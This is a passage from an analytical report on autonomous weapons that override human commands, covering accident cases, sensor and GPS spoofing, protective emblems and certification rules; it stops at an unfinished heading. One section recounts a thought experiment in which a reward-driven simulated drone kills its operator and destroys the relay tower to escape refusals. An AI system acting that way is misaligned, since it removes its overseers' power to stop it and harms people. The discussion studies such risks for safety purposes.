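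This is the best precedent for letting a machine's instruction outrank a human one, but it is narrow. Pilots still carry out the manoeuvre, both crews want the same result, and the machines have more recent data on each other's height than the controller has. An enemy would have a strong reason to exploit a similar rule in a weapon.

One lesson of Überlingen is that everyone who might act on the original plan needs to know when a weapon diverts from it. A commander who does not know that a munition has turned away might send troops across the field where it is about to land.

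### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

Petrov said later that a real American attack would hardly have begun with five missiles, and that he did not trust the system, which was new. Ground radars had not confirmed a launch, although missiles would have taken some minutes to come into their view. The system had rated the alert's reliability at the highest level, so a rule requiring high certainty before an override would have given no protection.

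Accounts of the night often exaggerate Petrov's role. He could not have launched anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. Much of the story also rests on his own recollections years later. Still, a warning passed on as genuine would have pushed leaders to decide within minutes, at one of the tensest times of the Cold War.

A rule requiring confirmation from the radars would also have held back a response, because sunlight on clouds could not have caused a false radar detection. Petrov's judgment about the number of missiles is harder to turn into a rule. "Treat fewer than ten missiles as a false alarm" would have been correct that night, but it would invite an enemy to attack with nine. Petrov could treat the small number as one clue among several without committing anyone to the same conclusion next time.

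### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the total above 170.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, but its preliminary inquiry reportedly found American forces likely responsible. A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion in September. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports the mission's finding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission called the attack a war crime and judged that American forces had acted recklessly, according to *UN says US strikes in Iran were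 war crimes* (Ynet, 2026). The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

Why the building was a target is less clear:

- Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry blamed outdated coding of the target by the Defense Intelligence Agency.
- Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that officials had thought the building was an arms depot, and that there was at first some confusion about why it was on the list.
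- The UN mission found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

These accounts may be compatible, since a commander's reported presence could have moved an old entry up the list.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that an analyst noted the change in 2019, but the note never reached commanders because the analyst's software was not connected to the official target database. The imagery behind the strike was reportedly seven years old.

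American forces used AI in the campaign. Officials said that the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and suggests targets, helped them choose priorities, and by O'Connor's account American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody has publicly established that AI caused this error. In March, sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed human analysts, and Just Security reports that officials considered an AI error unlikely. O'Connor's later article mentions reports of old intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. AI could also have contributed indirectly, by producing targets faster than people could check them. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,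 critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

An override condition like the hypothetical munition's might not have saved the school, because it depends on detecting a red cross, which schools do not normally display. A check before launch would have had a much better chance. Planning software could block an attack on a fixed target if the latest image were more than, say, 30 days old, or if a public map listed a school there. Satellite images had shown new walls and a separate entrance, and business listings included the school. The age of an image is also easy to measure and hard for an enemy to fake.

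Such a rule would have stopped other strikes too, and the number of first-day targets that had recent images is not public. A commander who found hundreds of targets blocked might have cancelled the rule for the whole list. The rule would work better if staff applied it weeks earlier, when they still had time to update the images. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would prevent such harm.

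The check also needs a source that does not share the original error. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, and Technology and Society attributes the mistake to faulty maps and a flawed review. American databases of protected sites still held the embassy's old address, so checking the target against them did not reveal the error. For the school in Minab, a public map was better than the military database. In another city the database might be better, which is a reason to check both and send any disagreement to a person.

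### The drone that did not attack its operator

In May 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence missiles. He said the drone killed its operator when the operator kept refusing permission to strike. After its designers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. News outlets around the world repeated the story as a test result.

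Hamilton then said he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how any weapon has behaved.

The thought experiment is reasonable. Software rewarded only for destroying targets has an incentive to remove whatever stops it, including an operator's refusal. A fixed override condition does not create this incentive because it has no score to increase. But if designers trained the surrounding targeting software by reward, that software might have the incentive, and they would have to make sure it could not interfere with the override condition or the operator's messages.

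### Comparing the cases

| Case | What people ordered or decided | What the machine's data showed | What prevailed | Would a rule written beforehand have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Climb | One sensor falsely showed the nose too high; the other disagreed | The machine, wrongly | Very probably: act only if both sensors agree |
| Tornado, 2003 | Fire | A jet misclassified as a missile | Both agreed, wrongly | Probably: narrower criteria or a short delay |
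| F/A-18, 2003 | Make the launchers ready | A missile that did not exist | The machine, wrongly | Probably: separate approval to fire |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Fire | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | The people, wrongly | Probably, but a strict rule could endanger the ship |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Fire | Friendly helicopters, but only on another aircraft's screens | The people, wrongly | Only with a data link |
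| Überlingen, 2002 | Controller: Tupolev to descend | Tupolev should climb, Boeing should descend | One crew followed each | Very probably: a single priority rule |
| Petrov, 1983 | Report a false alarm | Five missiles that did not exist | The person, rightly | It would have agreed with him: wait for radar |
| Minab, 2026 | Strike | Old target data; newer images showed a school | The people, wrongly | Probably: refuse old images and check public maps |

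The rules in the last column rely heavily on hindsight, because anyone who knows how an accident happened can write a rule that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether the designers had reason to write that rule at the time. Boeing did, since engineers have long known not to let a dangerous function depend on a single sensor. It is less clear that anyone in 1988 would have chosen the exact combination of conditions that fits the Vincennes case, in which the aircraft was climbing, sending a civilian transponder code and flying in a commercial air corridor.

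Eight cases are far too few to estimate how often people or machines are right. They come from different decades and technologies, and several involve no weapon. None includes a weapon that fired after an explicit order to hold fire, so they cannot show directly whether firing against such an order would ever save more people than it killed.

The biggest gap in accident investigations is the decisions that turned out well. Investigators examine the airliner that a ship shot down, but usually not the many that ships correctly left alone, or the attackers that crews stopped by firing promptly. A rule can therefore do well when tested against past disasters and still block many sound decisions. A trial period like the one Milli and colleagues proposed, in which the software only records what it would have refused, would help reveal those decisions.

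## Spoofing: tests and incidents in which false signals trigger or block a rule

An enemy who learns a weapon's override condition can plant misleading data, for example by painting a red cross on a barracks. No enemy planted the misleading data behind the 737 MAX crashes, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 or the Minab strike.

### Why a fixed rule invites imitation

The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) opens with an imagined attack in which uncrewed carriers pose as a medical convoy. Their transponder codes, movements and digital signatures all match those of a medical convoy, so a surveillance system classifies them as medical and a second system withholds fire. Both systems apply their rules correctly, but the signals are false. The carriers then drive closer and release attack drones.

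The better an army's systems are at recognising protected status, the more an enemy can gain by faking it, which the essay calls a compliance paradox. People fall for fakes too, but some soldiers are more suspicious than others. Software responds the same way each time, so an enemy can find out by trial what makes it break off an attack, then use that against every weapon that runs it.

Secrecy only delays this, because every munition that turns away gives observers a clue to the rule. An army could make its weapons less predictable by having them ignore some markers at random, but that would mean choosing to bomb some real hospitals.

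### Four channels of deception

| Channel | False or blocked signal | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| What the sensor sees | A fake emblem on a barracks | Lawful attack withheld |
| | A hidden emblem on a hospital | Protected target struck |
| Position and time | The weapon miscalculates where it is, or what time it is | Either of these errors |
| Friend-or-foe identity | An enemy aircraft passes as friendly or civilian | Lawful attack withheld |
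| | A friendly or civilian aircraft's signal does not get through | Friendly or protected target struck |
| Command link | A forged order to attack or turn back | False order obeyed |
| | A real recall that the weapon never receives or takes for a fake | Genuine recall ignored |

False signals are more dangerous when they trigger an override that fires the weapon. In 1991, chaff from a friendly ship accidentally drew gunfire from the USS Jarrett. If a gun could override an order to hold fire whenever it detected an incoming missile, an enemy could try to cause the same error deliberately.

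### What a camera can be made to see

Road signs are the closest well-tested equivalent of a protective emblem, since both are standard flat symbols that software must recognise from a distance. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested patterns that people see as logos or graffiti but car software detects as road signs. The patterns worked in 83.3% of physical tests on average, across different distances, angles and lighting. They also worked 97% of the time on commercial systems from two leading car brands, though the researchers did not know the systems' internal design.

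A weapon that mistook such a pattern for a red cross would turn away from a lawful target. An officer who checked the image would see only a logo and would have good reason to cancel the diversion. Painting a real red cross on a barracks is cruder, but it would fool both the weapon and the officer.

Older methods did much worse on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide real signs from four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, two worked every time and 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies. This suggests that keeping a weapon's software secret gives some protection, although later results from Ma and colleagues suggest that this protection may not last.

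Part of the explanation is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore hide it every time the camera could detect it, while a fake sign has to be detected only once. Suppose the camera captures 20 images, and the result for each is independent. A pattern that hides the sign in 90% of images would hide it in all 20 only about 12% of the time. A pattern that creates a false sign in 10% of images would succeed at least once about 88% of the time.

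A munition with such a memory would be better at sparing a hospital that it glimpsed through smoke, but easier to fool with a fake. The invented munition instead needs a high score for a full second, so a fake that works only in flashes would not fool it. But the munition could also miss a real cross that appears for half a second.

Tests from the air are less extensive. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used printed patterns to hide cars from software that analyses overhead images. The best design in simulation cut the software's detection score by about 86%, but a different design worked best outdoors, where it cut the score by 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the software, an older program called YOLOv3, so an enemy facing an unknown weapon would probably do worse. The results also suggest that a weapon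 certified against the most effective simulated deception may still fail against another one in the field.

### False positions

The best evidence of large-scale deception comes from satellite navigation. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed position reports from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. It found 31 persistent hotspots of impossible movement, at least 22 with strong evidence of GPS spoofing. One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and remained stuck for more than five weeks. Another was in the Strait of Hormuz, over a year before the 2026 Iran war.

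Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* reports that the airline association's database recorded 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, and 67% more jamming.

These figures do not show how often a weapon would be deceived. Civilian GPS signals normally carry no proof of origin, while military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge. Iran claimed in 2011 that it had captured an American RQ-170 drone by falsifying its navigation signals, but American officials blamed a malfunction.

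A false position can defeat a rule even when the camera works. The hypothetical munition diverts only if its navigation system places the cross on the building it was ordered to strike. If that system were wrong by the width of a street, the munition might place the cross on the building next door and strike the hospital.

Raymaker and colleagues detected spoofing by looking for ships that appeared to be on land, exceeded 60 knots or jumped more than five kilometres from their predicted course. They checked whether other ships nearby had similar problems at the same time, since a faulty transponder affects only one ship. The method is good for mapping dangerous areas, but it needs half an hour of data to confirm an episode, and its five-kilometre limit is too coarse to tell one building from another. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a public tool that uses similar data, flags events that may not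 be spoofing.

A single munition has no fleet to compare itself with, but it can check satellite positions against inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration without using an outside signal. The sensors' errors grow over time but should stay fairly small during a three-minute flight. An undersea patrol lasting weeks would need another check, such as a map of the seabed.

Civil aviation also relies on crews and records. EASA (2026), the European aviation safety agency, updated its guidance in July with standard wording for pilots and controllers to use during interference. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boeing monitor that logs the symptoms of interference and each aircraft's position at the time. A munition has no pilot to notice that something is wrong, and its log may not survive.

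### Identity signals and commands

Armed forces publish little about how well their friend-or-foe equipment and weapon links resist deception. Modern military friend-or-foe sets encrypt the query and the reply, so a correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft carries friendly equipment. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may fail to reply, as the British Tornado did in 2003, and an enemy could try to block replies by jamming.

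Friendly crews may also switch off their identification sets to avoid being found. In the Second World War, British night fighters carried a device that triggered the identification sets of German aircraft and homed in on their replies. A crew that switches off its set loses its protection from its own side's weapons.

Civilian identity signals are easier to fake because anyone can broadcast them. Raymaker and colleagues distinguished regional GPS spoofing from "self-spoofing", in which a ship falsifies its own reported position while its GPS works properly. An attacking pilot could likewise transmit a civilian code.

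The closest public evidence on radio links again comes from civil aviation. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes attacks on aviation communications that delayed flights and created safety risks at airports. A weapon that obeys forged messages could do far more harm than delaying a flight, though a military link should be much better protected.

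### When deception is a crime

*Perfidy* means inviting an enemy to believe that the law of war requires them to protect you, intending to betray that trust. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing anyone this way. The standard example is pretending to surrender and then shooting. The convoy in the Lieber Institute essay would also be perfidy if the people who sent it planned the deception.

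Painting a red cross on a barracks breaks the rule against misusing the emblem, but it becomes perfidy only if someone uses the false protection to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Deceptions such as camouflage, decoys and false information are legal ruses. Misleading a weapon about its own position will often be a legal ruse too, because it does not exploit anyone's respect for protected status.

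How perfidy applies is less clear when the deception targets software, which cannot trust or believe anything. The Lieber Institute essay argues that the law should look at what the software does, so software that withholds a lawful attack because of a false sign of protection has relied on that sign in the relevant sense. This is persuasive, since the people who wrote the software's rule did trust the emblem and the software was acting for them. If fooling software were legal, armies would also have a reason to build weapons that ignored emblems.

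An enemy might broadcast a signal that sounds like random noise but makes a particular system detect a medical convoy. No person would recognise the signal as a false emblem, so investigators might struggle to prove that anyone intended it as one. A government could also blame a learning system for discovering the trick by itself.

### The deception objection to minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz expected critics to say that enemies would fool their weapon, which turns away from unexpected protective symbols. They gave several replies, some stronger than others.

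They pointed out that faking an emblem is illegal, but conceded that many fighters ignore the law. They also suggested checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross and watching for new emblems from the air. These checks could expose a fake cross that has been on a barracks for weeks, but probably not one that appears an hour before a strike.

The restriction to unexpected symbols helps only with fakes that planners already know about, because any fake that appears after planning is unexpected. A real hospital that moved in after planning is also unexpected, and the weapon's main purpose is to protect such places. Logging each refusal would at least help investigators find fakes later.

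Galliott and Scholz relied on a dispute about stop signs when they discussed hidden patterns. A study published in 2018 had used stickers to make software classify stop signs as speed limit signs. After an early version appeared, another team replied in 2017 that the study's cropped images made the task unrealistically easy and that standard detectors still recognised the signs. The later tests by Ma and colleagues used complete commercial systems in real cars, so the problem can no longer be dismissed as a laboratory artefact.

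Their best reply is to publish the code and training images so that everyone can test and improve them. But publication also lets an enemy practise deceiving the software. Wang and colleagues had poor results against unfamiliar commercial systems, which suggests that knowing a system helps an attacker. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the list of emblems the weapon respects, which hospitals need anyway, and let testers from several governments examine the recognition software in private.

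### When fake markers outnumber real ones

The earlier example of 10,000 ordered strikes, 50 of them on protected targets, shows how much deception a rule can withstand. Without deception, about 18% of the detector's stops were right. This is well above the 4.8% threshold for a wrongful strike that is 20 times as bad as a missed lawful one.

If the enemy puts false markers on 10% of the 9,950 lawful targets, and the markers work 90% of the time, they stop about 896 lawful strikes. Ordinary false alarms on the unmarked targets stop another 179, bringing the total to about 1,075. The detector still makes 45 correct stops, but these are now only about 4% of all stops. The rule no longer reduces total harm, which is 1,175 with the detector and 1,000 without it.

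The table compares some responses. The registry is a hypothetical list of protected sites that the weapon checks before it turns away. It wrongly confirms 5% of the mistaken stops, for example because it still lists a clinic that has closed.

| Rule | Protected targets struck | Lawful strikes stopped | Stops that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 50 | 0 | None made | 1,000 |
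| Stop after one detection | 5 | 1,075 | 4% | 1,175 |
| Stop if two programs using one camera agree | 9.5 on average | 899 | 4% | 1,089 |
| Stop if a registry listing 80% of protected targets confirms | 14 | 54 | 40% | 334 |
| Stop if a registry listing 30% of protected targets confirms | 36.5 on average | 54 | 20% | 784 |

A second program barely helps if the markers fool both. The registry makes the rule worthwhile again, but even with 80% of the truly protected people listed, the weapon strikes 14 protected targets instead of five.

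The 30% figure may be more realistic. Planners would normally have checked the same registry before ordering a strike, so the protected places still on the target list would mostly be ones missing from the registry, such as a field hospital that opened yesterday. The registry would help more if the weapon had a newer copy than the planners did.

Where there is time for it, review by an officer is less harmful to protected people. Suppose officers can quickly order a second strike after a mistaken stop, which halves the loss from that stop, but also wrongly reverse one in ten correct stops. The total loss falls to about 727, and the number of protected targets struck rises only from five to 9.5 on average.

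The conclusion that the rule fails also depends heavily on how much worse a wrongful strike is assumed to be than a missed lawful one. If it were 24 times as bad, the original rule would still be worth keeping. If it were 20 times as bad, the rule would do more harm than good once false markers appeared on about 8% of lawful targets. An enemy would probably mark its most valuable targets first, which would make the rule fail sooner.

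If commanders then switched the rule off, 50 protected targets would be struck instead of five. The enemy's paint would have endangered those patients even though it hid no hospitals.

### What a digital emblem can prove

A red cross is easy to copy because medical units need to be able to make one from whatever is available. Since 2020 the ICRC has been working on a digital emblem that would be much harder to forge. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* says the emblem would mark digital assets, such as a hospital's computer systems, to protect them from cyber operations. It is not meant for buildings, and ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati stress that it is not a cybersecurity tool.

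The ICRC presented a prototype of the emblem on 9 July 2026. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies have tried it, but that further testing will take years and governments will have to add the emblem to the law of war.

Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) reason in *Digital Emblems*, a draft set of requirements for internet engineers, that armed forces will pay attention to a digital emblem only if they are confident that targets "cannot fake protection" and that checking the emblem will not warn the target. The draft therefore calls for emblems that outsiders can authenticate without being noticed. It also requires a way to deal with stolen keys, such as cancelling permissions or letting them expire quickly.

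Authentication can prove that a particular authority approved an emblem for a particular asset and that nobody has altered the emblem since. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) supports one such design with formal security proofs and a prototype. But authentication cannot establish what is inside a building, so if a government approves an emblem for a barracks, every signature will still be valid.

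The choice of authority is therefore crucial. The ICRC wants no central body to control the emblem, so that each competent authority can decide when its own medical services should display it. In a war, an attacker would then often have to trust the enemy's government. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) prefer a central, neutral authority in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, and suggest the ICRC. Such an authority would be easier to trust, but protected units would lose some control over when to reveal themselves, and hackers would have one obvious target.

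Hinck and colleagues, who work at German military institutions, propose a machine-readable emblem for physical places. A hospital would transmit a radar signal, and an approaching weapon would look up the hospital's position in a database. The weapon would then exchange signals with an electronic tag at the hospital before breaking off its attack. Requiring all three checks to agree would make the emblem harder to fake, but the exchange with the tag could warn the hospital that a weapon was coming. An enemy could use a fake hospital as an alarm, a danger Fainchtein and colleagues want to avoid.

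They also suggest tagging all handheld weapons and treating people without a tag as protected, but a soldier could easily gain protection by removing the tag. A power cut or a jammer could stop the hospital emblem from transmitting, which would endanger the patients rather than the attacker. Hinck and colleagues also warn that an automatic stop makes faking a protected signal more useful, and that operators may never learn that their weapon spared something.

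A further drawback of secret checking is that the hospital cannot prove later that an attacker knew about its emblem, because nobody can detect the check. The hospital could prove only that the emblem was available at the time. The weapon's log could provide the missing evidence, if the army that fired the weapon were willing to share it.

### Rules for signals that nobody can authenticate

Weapons will still receive many signals of uncertain origin. Under one simple rule, such a signal may make a weapon hold fire but may never make it shoot. Silence should count as such a signal, because otherwise an enemy could get a friendly aircraft shot down by jamming its reply. When the weapon is attacking, the rule means that a forger can at worst stop the attack, but it also makes stopping the attack easy. The rule is much more dangerous for an interceptor, because an incoming missile could send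 a false friendly signal and stop the interceptor from protecting the people below.

Designers can require confirmation through independent channels, such as a camera and a database, so that one trick does not work on both. This helps only if the enemy cannot attack both at once. heise's *Study* describes measurements in the Baltic Sea that showed a shift from simple jamming towards coordinated spoofing and jamming. An enemy could similarly forge one of a weapon's signals while blocking the one that would expose the forgery. Real hospitals may also fail this check, since a tent with a painted cross may have no transmitter and no entry in any database.

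Expiry limits how long a stolen key or an old emblem remains useful, but it depends on a trustworthy clock, and many devices get their time from satellites. A munition can avoid relying on satellites by counting the seconds since launch on its own clock, but a drone that waits for months cannot do this as easily. Short expiry times also cause problems for a hospital that loses its internet connection and cannot renew its emblem.

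The hardest case is a recall that may be fake. If ignoring a genuine recall is 20 times as bad as obeying a fake one, a weapon should turn back whenever the chance that the recall is genuine exceeds about 4.8%. Suppose commanders would recall all 50 munitions that are heading for protected targets. If an enemy could send equally convincing recalls to more than 1,000 other munitions, the chance that any given recall was genuine would fall below 4.8%, and ignoring all recalls would become the better policy.

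Authentication prevents most forged recalls from working, but jamming can corrupt a genuine recall so that it fails the check. A drone with spare fuel can circle and request the message again, although an enemy could keep it circling until the fuel runs out. A munition seconds from its last safe diversion point cannot wait, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it should risk obeying a forged recall or ignoring a genuine one.

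They can make that choice less often by using separate keys for recalls and attack orders, and sharing the recall key with more commanders so that someone can always reach the weapon. Wider sharing makes the recall key easier to steal, but a thief could use it only to cancel attacks until the army replaced it, whereas a stolen attack key could get people killed immediately.

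## Who certifies an override condition, and on what evidence

Someone has to approve a weapon's override conditions before the weapon is used in combat. No armed force has publicly described a procedure for certifying a weapon to override human commands. The United States has four relevant kinds of approval, which people often confuse with one another.

| Approval | What it settles | Who gives it in the United States |
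|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Whether troops could use the weapon lawfully | Military lawyers, with the Pentagon's general counsel coordinating |
| Safety certification | Whether a fault could hurt the wrong people, and who accepts the remaining risk | Safety boards and acquisition officials |
| Operational testing | Whether the weapon works for ordinary crews against a realistic enemy | The services' test agencies, with a central Pentagon office overseeing major programmes |
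| Acceptance for one mission | Whether the weapon suits this target, in this place, today | The commander |

An override condition could pass all four reviews without anyone examining it. A rule that turns a munition away from hospitals is unlikely to make the munition unlawful, so a lawyer has little reason to ask how often the rule works. Safety boards worry mainly about explosives that go off at the wrong time. Testers may count every diversion as a miss. The commander then assumes somebody else has checked the override threshold.

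Safety certification is the closest existing model for certifying an override condition. The Pentagon's system safety standard, Military Standard 882E, requires more rigorous safety work on software that has more control over a hazard. A named official must also accept any remaining risk, and higher risks require a more senior official. But the standard covers accidents, and a weapon that overrides a commander's order by correctly following its rule has not had an accident in the usual sense.

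### The American senior review

Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

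In the first review, the officials check the design and the plans, including whether the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they check that tests have shown, for example, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Neither review specifically covers a weapon that overrides its operator, though the officials would presumably consider a rule for sparing hospitals when they check the risks to non-targets.

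A working group supports the officials. Its members come from the officials' offices, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the test office and the Joint Staff. If a military service asks, the group also advises on whether a weapon needs the review. The official who led the 2023 update told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

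Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised defences of crewed bases, ships and vehicles that fire only on objects, to stop sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels that fire only on objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

The hypothetical munition falls into the first group because a human chose its target, so the senior officials would never review its rule for turning away from a red cross. Skipping the review is defensible because the rule can only cancel attacks, but a munition diverted to a badly chosen landing field could still kill people. A munition with an override that let it fire would normally need the review.

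The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review in cases of "urgent military need", but the weapon must still meet the directive's separate testing requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

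The public knows almost nothing about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes officials repeatedly declining to discuss any specific weapon. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon or considered an override.

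The overdue 2026 revision has changed none of this so far. The president's memorandum also orders an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy has never had a fixed revision cycle before.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a 90-day rewrite would shorten testing. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or allied troops, leading host countries to expel American forces. Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the 2023 update, was less concerned. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he would like Congress to write human judgment into law.

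The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted such a law. Its June 2026 text would put the review process into statute, require records of target-selection data and logic, and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The repository could matter most for overrides, because a wrongful refusal that harms nobody may otherwise leave no public record. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

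### A smaller test office

The reliability of a review depends on the quality of the tests behind it. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees realistic testing of major weapons and is separate from the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). CBS News reported that the Pentagon also ended all work for the office by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre.

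Hegseth called the lost functions redundant and expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. About a year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO wrote that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

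Liang writes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would make it responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports in August, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Those reports would have been an obvious place for outsiders to learn how an override performed.

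### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own review and need not disclose the result, and many states have no known procedure. The United States has not joined the treaty but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, its directive calls for a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

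Legal reviewers consider a weapon's normal, expected use. They could often judge an older weapon by its physical effects, such as whether a bullet causes needless suffering. Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful depends on how its software behaves, so reviewers need test results that only engineers can produce. They also need to know where commanders will use the weapon, because a gun that fires despite a hold order might be lawful in mid-ocean but unlawful near an air corridor.

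Britain divides the work among several bodies. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out Article 36 reviews, according to a 2016 ministry publication. The ministry's rules for dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, require major defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The rules' standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. Like the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", it sets no numerical threshold for an override.

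Military aircraft in Britain also need approval from the Military Aviation Authority, which was created because an earlier approval failed. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document explaining why a system is safe enough. In a 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe, and had missed the hazard that destroyed the Nimrod. An override certificate could be wrong for the same reason if the certifiers treated years without a reported failure as proof that the override rule had been tested.

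### What aircraft and nuclear weapons add

Civil aviation has the most developed system for approving software that can overrule people. Engineers first classify each possible failure by its severity. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Developers of the most critical software must trace its code to written requirements and test every condition that could change a decision.

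These methods work much better for fixed rules than for learned ones. Developers can trace "switch off ten seconds before impact" to a few lines of code, but no single number among the millions in a recognition program corresponds to a written requirement.

American aviation regulators still approved MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing's early safety analysis covered a version that could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the regulators responsible did not know the size of the increase. The regulator had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. So an outside certifier helps only if it sees the final version and does enough of the checking itself.

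Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to an override, because they must work whenever a president orders their use and at no other time. Since 1968 American designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash.

Nobody could demonstrate such figures by trial, so engineers rely on physical barriers that fail separately. A *strong link* keeps the firing circuit open until it receives a particular pattern of pulses, which stray electricity is extremely unlikely to produce. A *weak link* is a vital part that fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can damage the strong link. Many weapons also have a coded lock that prevents their own crews from using them without authority.

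The engineers had reason to want several barriers. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, later judged that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

In this approach, the weapon stays locked unless it receives an authorization code. With an override to fire, the weapon supplies the missing authority itself. An override to withhold fire is more like an extra lock, and nuclear practice shows that any lock can also block a proper order. A certifier would therefore have to see how often the override blocks proper orders and how often it fails to block improper ones.

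Users may defeat a lock that they regard as an obstacle. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the lock codes for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force disputed this. If Blair was right, the certified lock provided no real protection in practice.

### How many tests are enough

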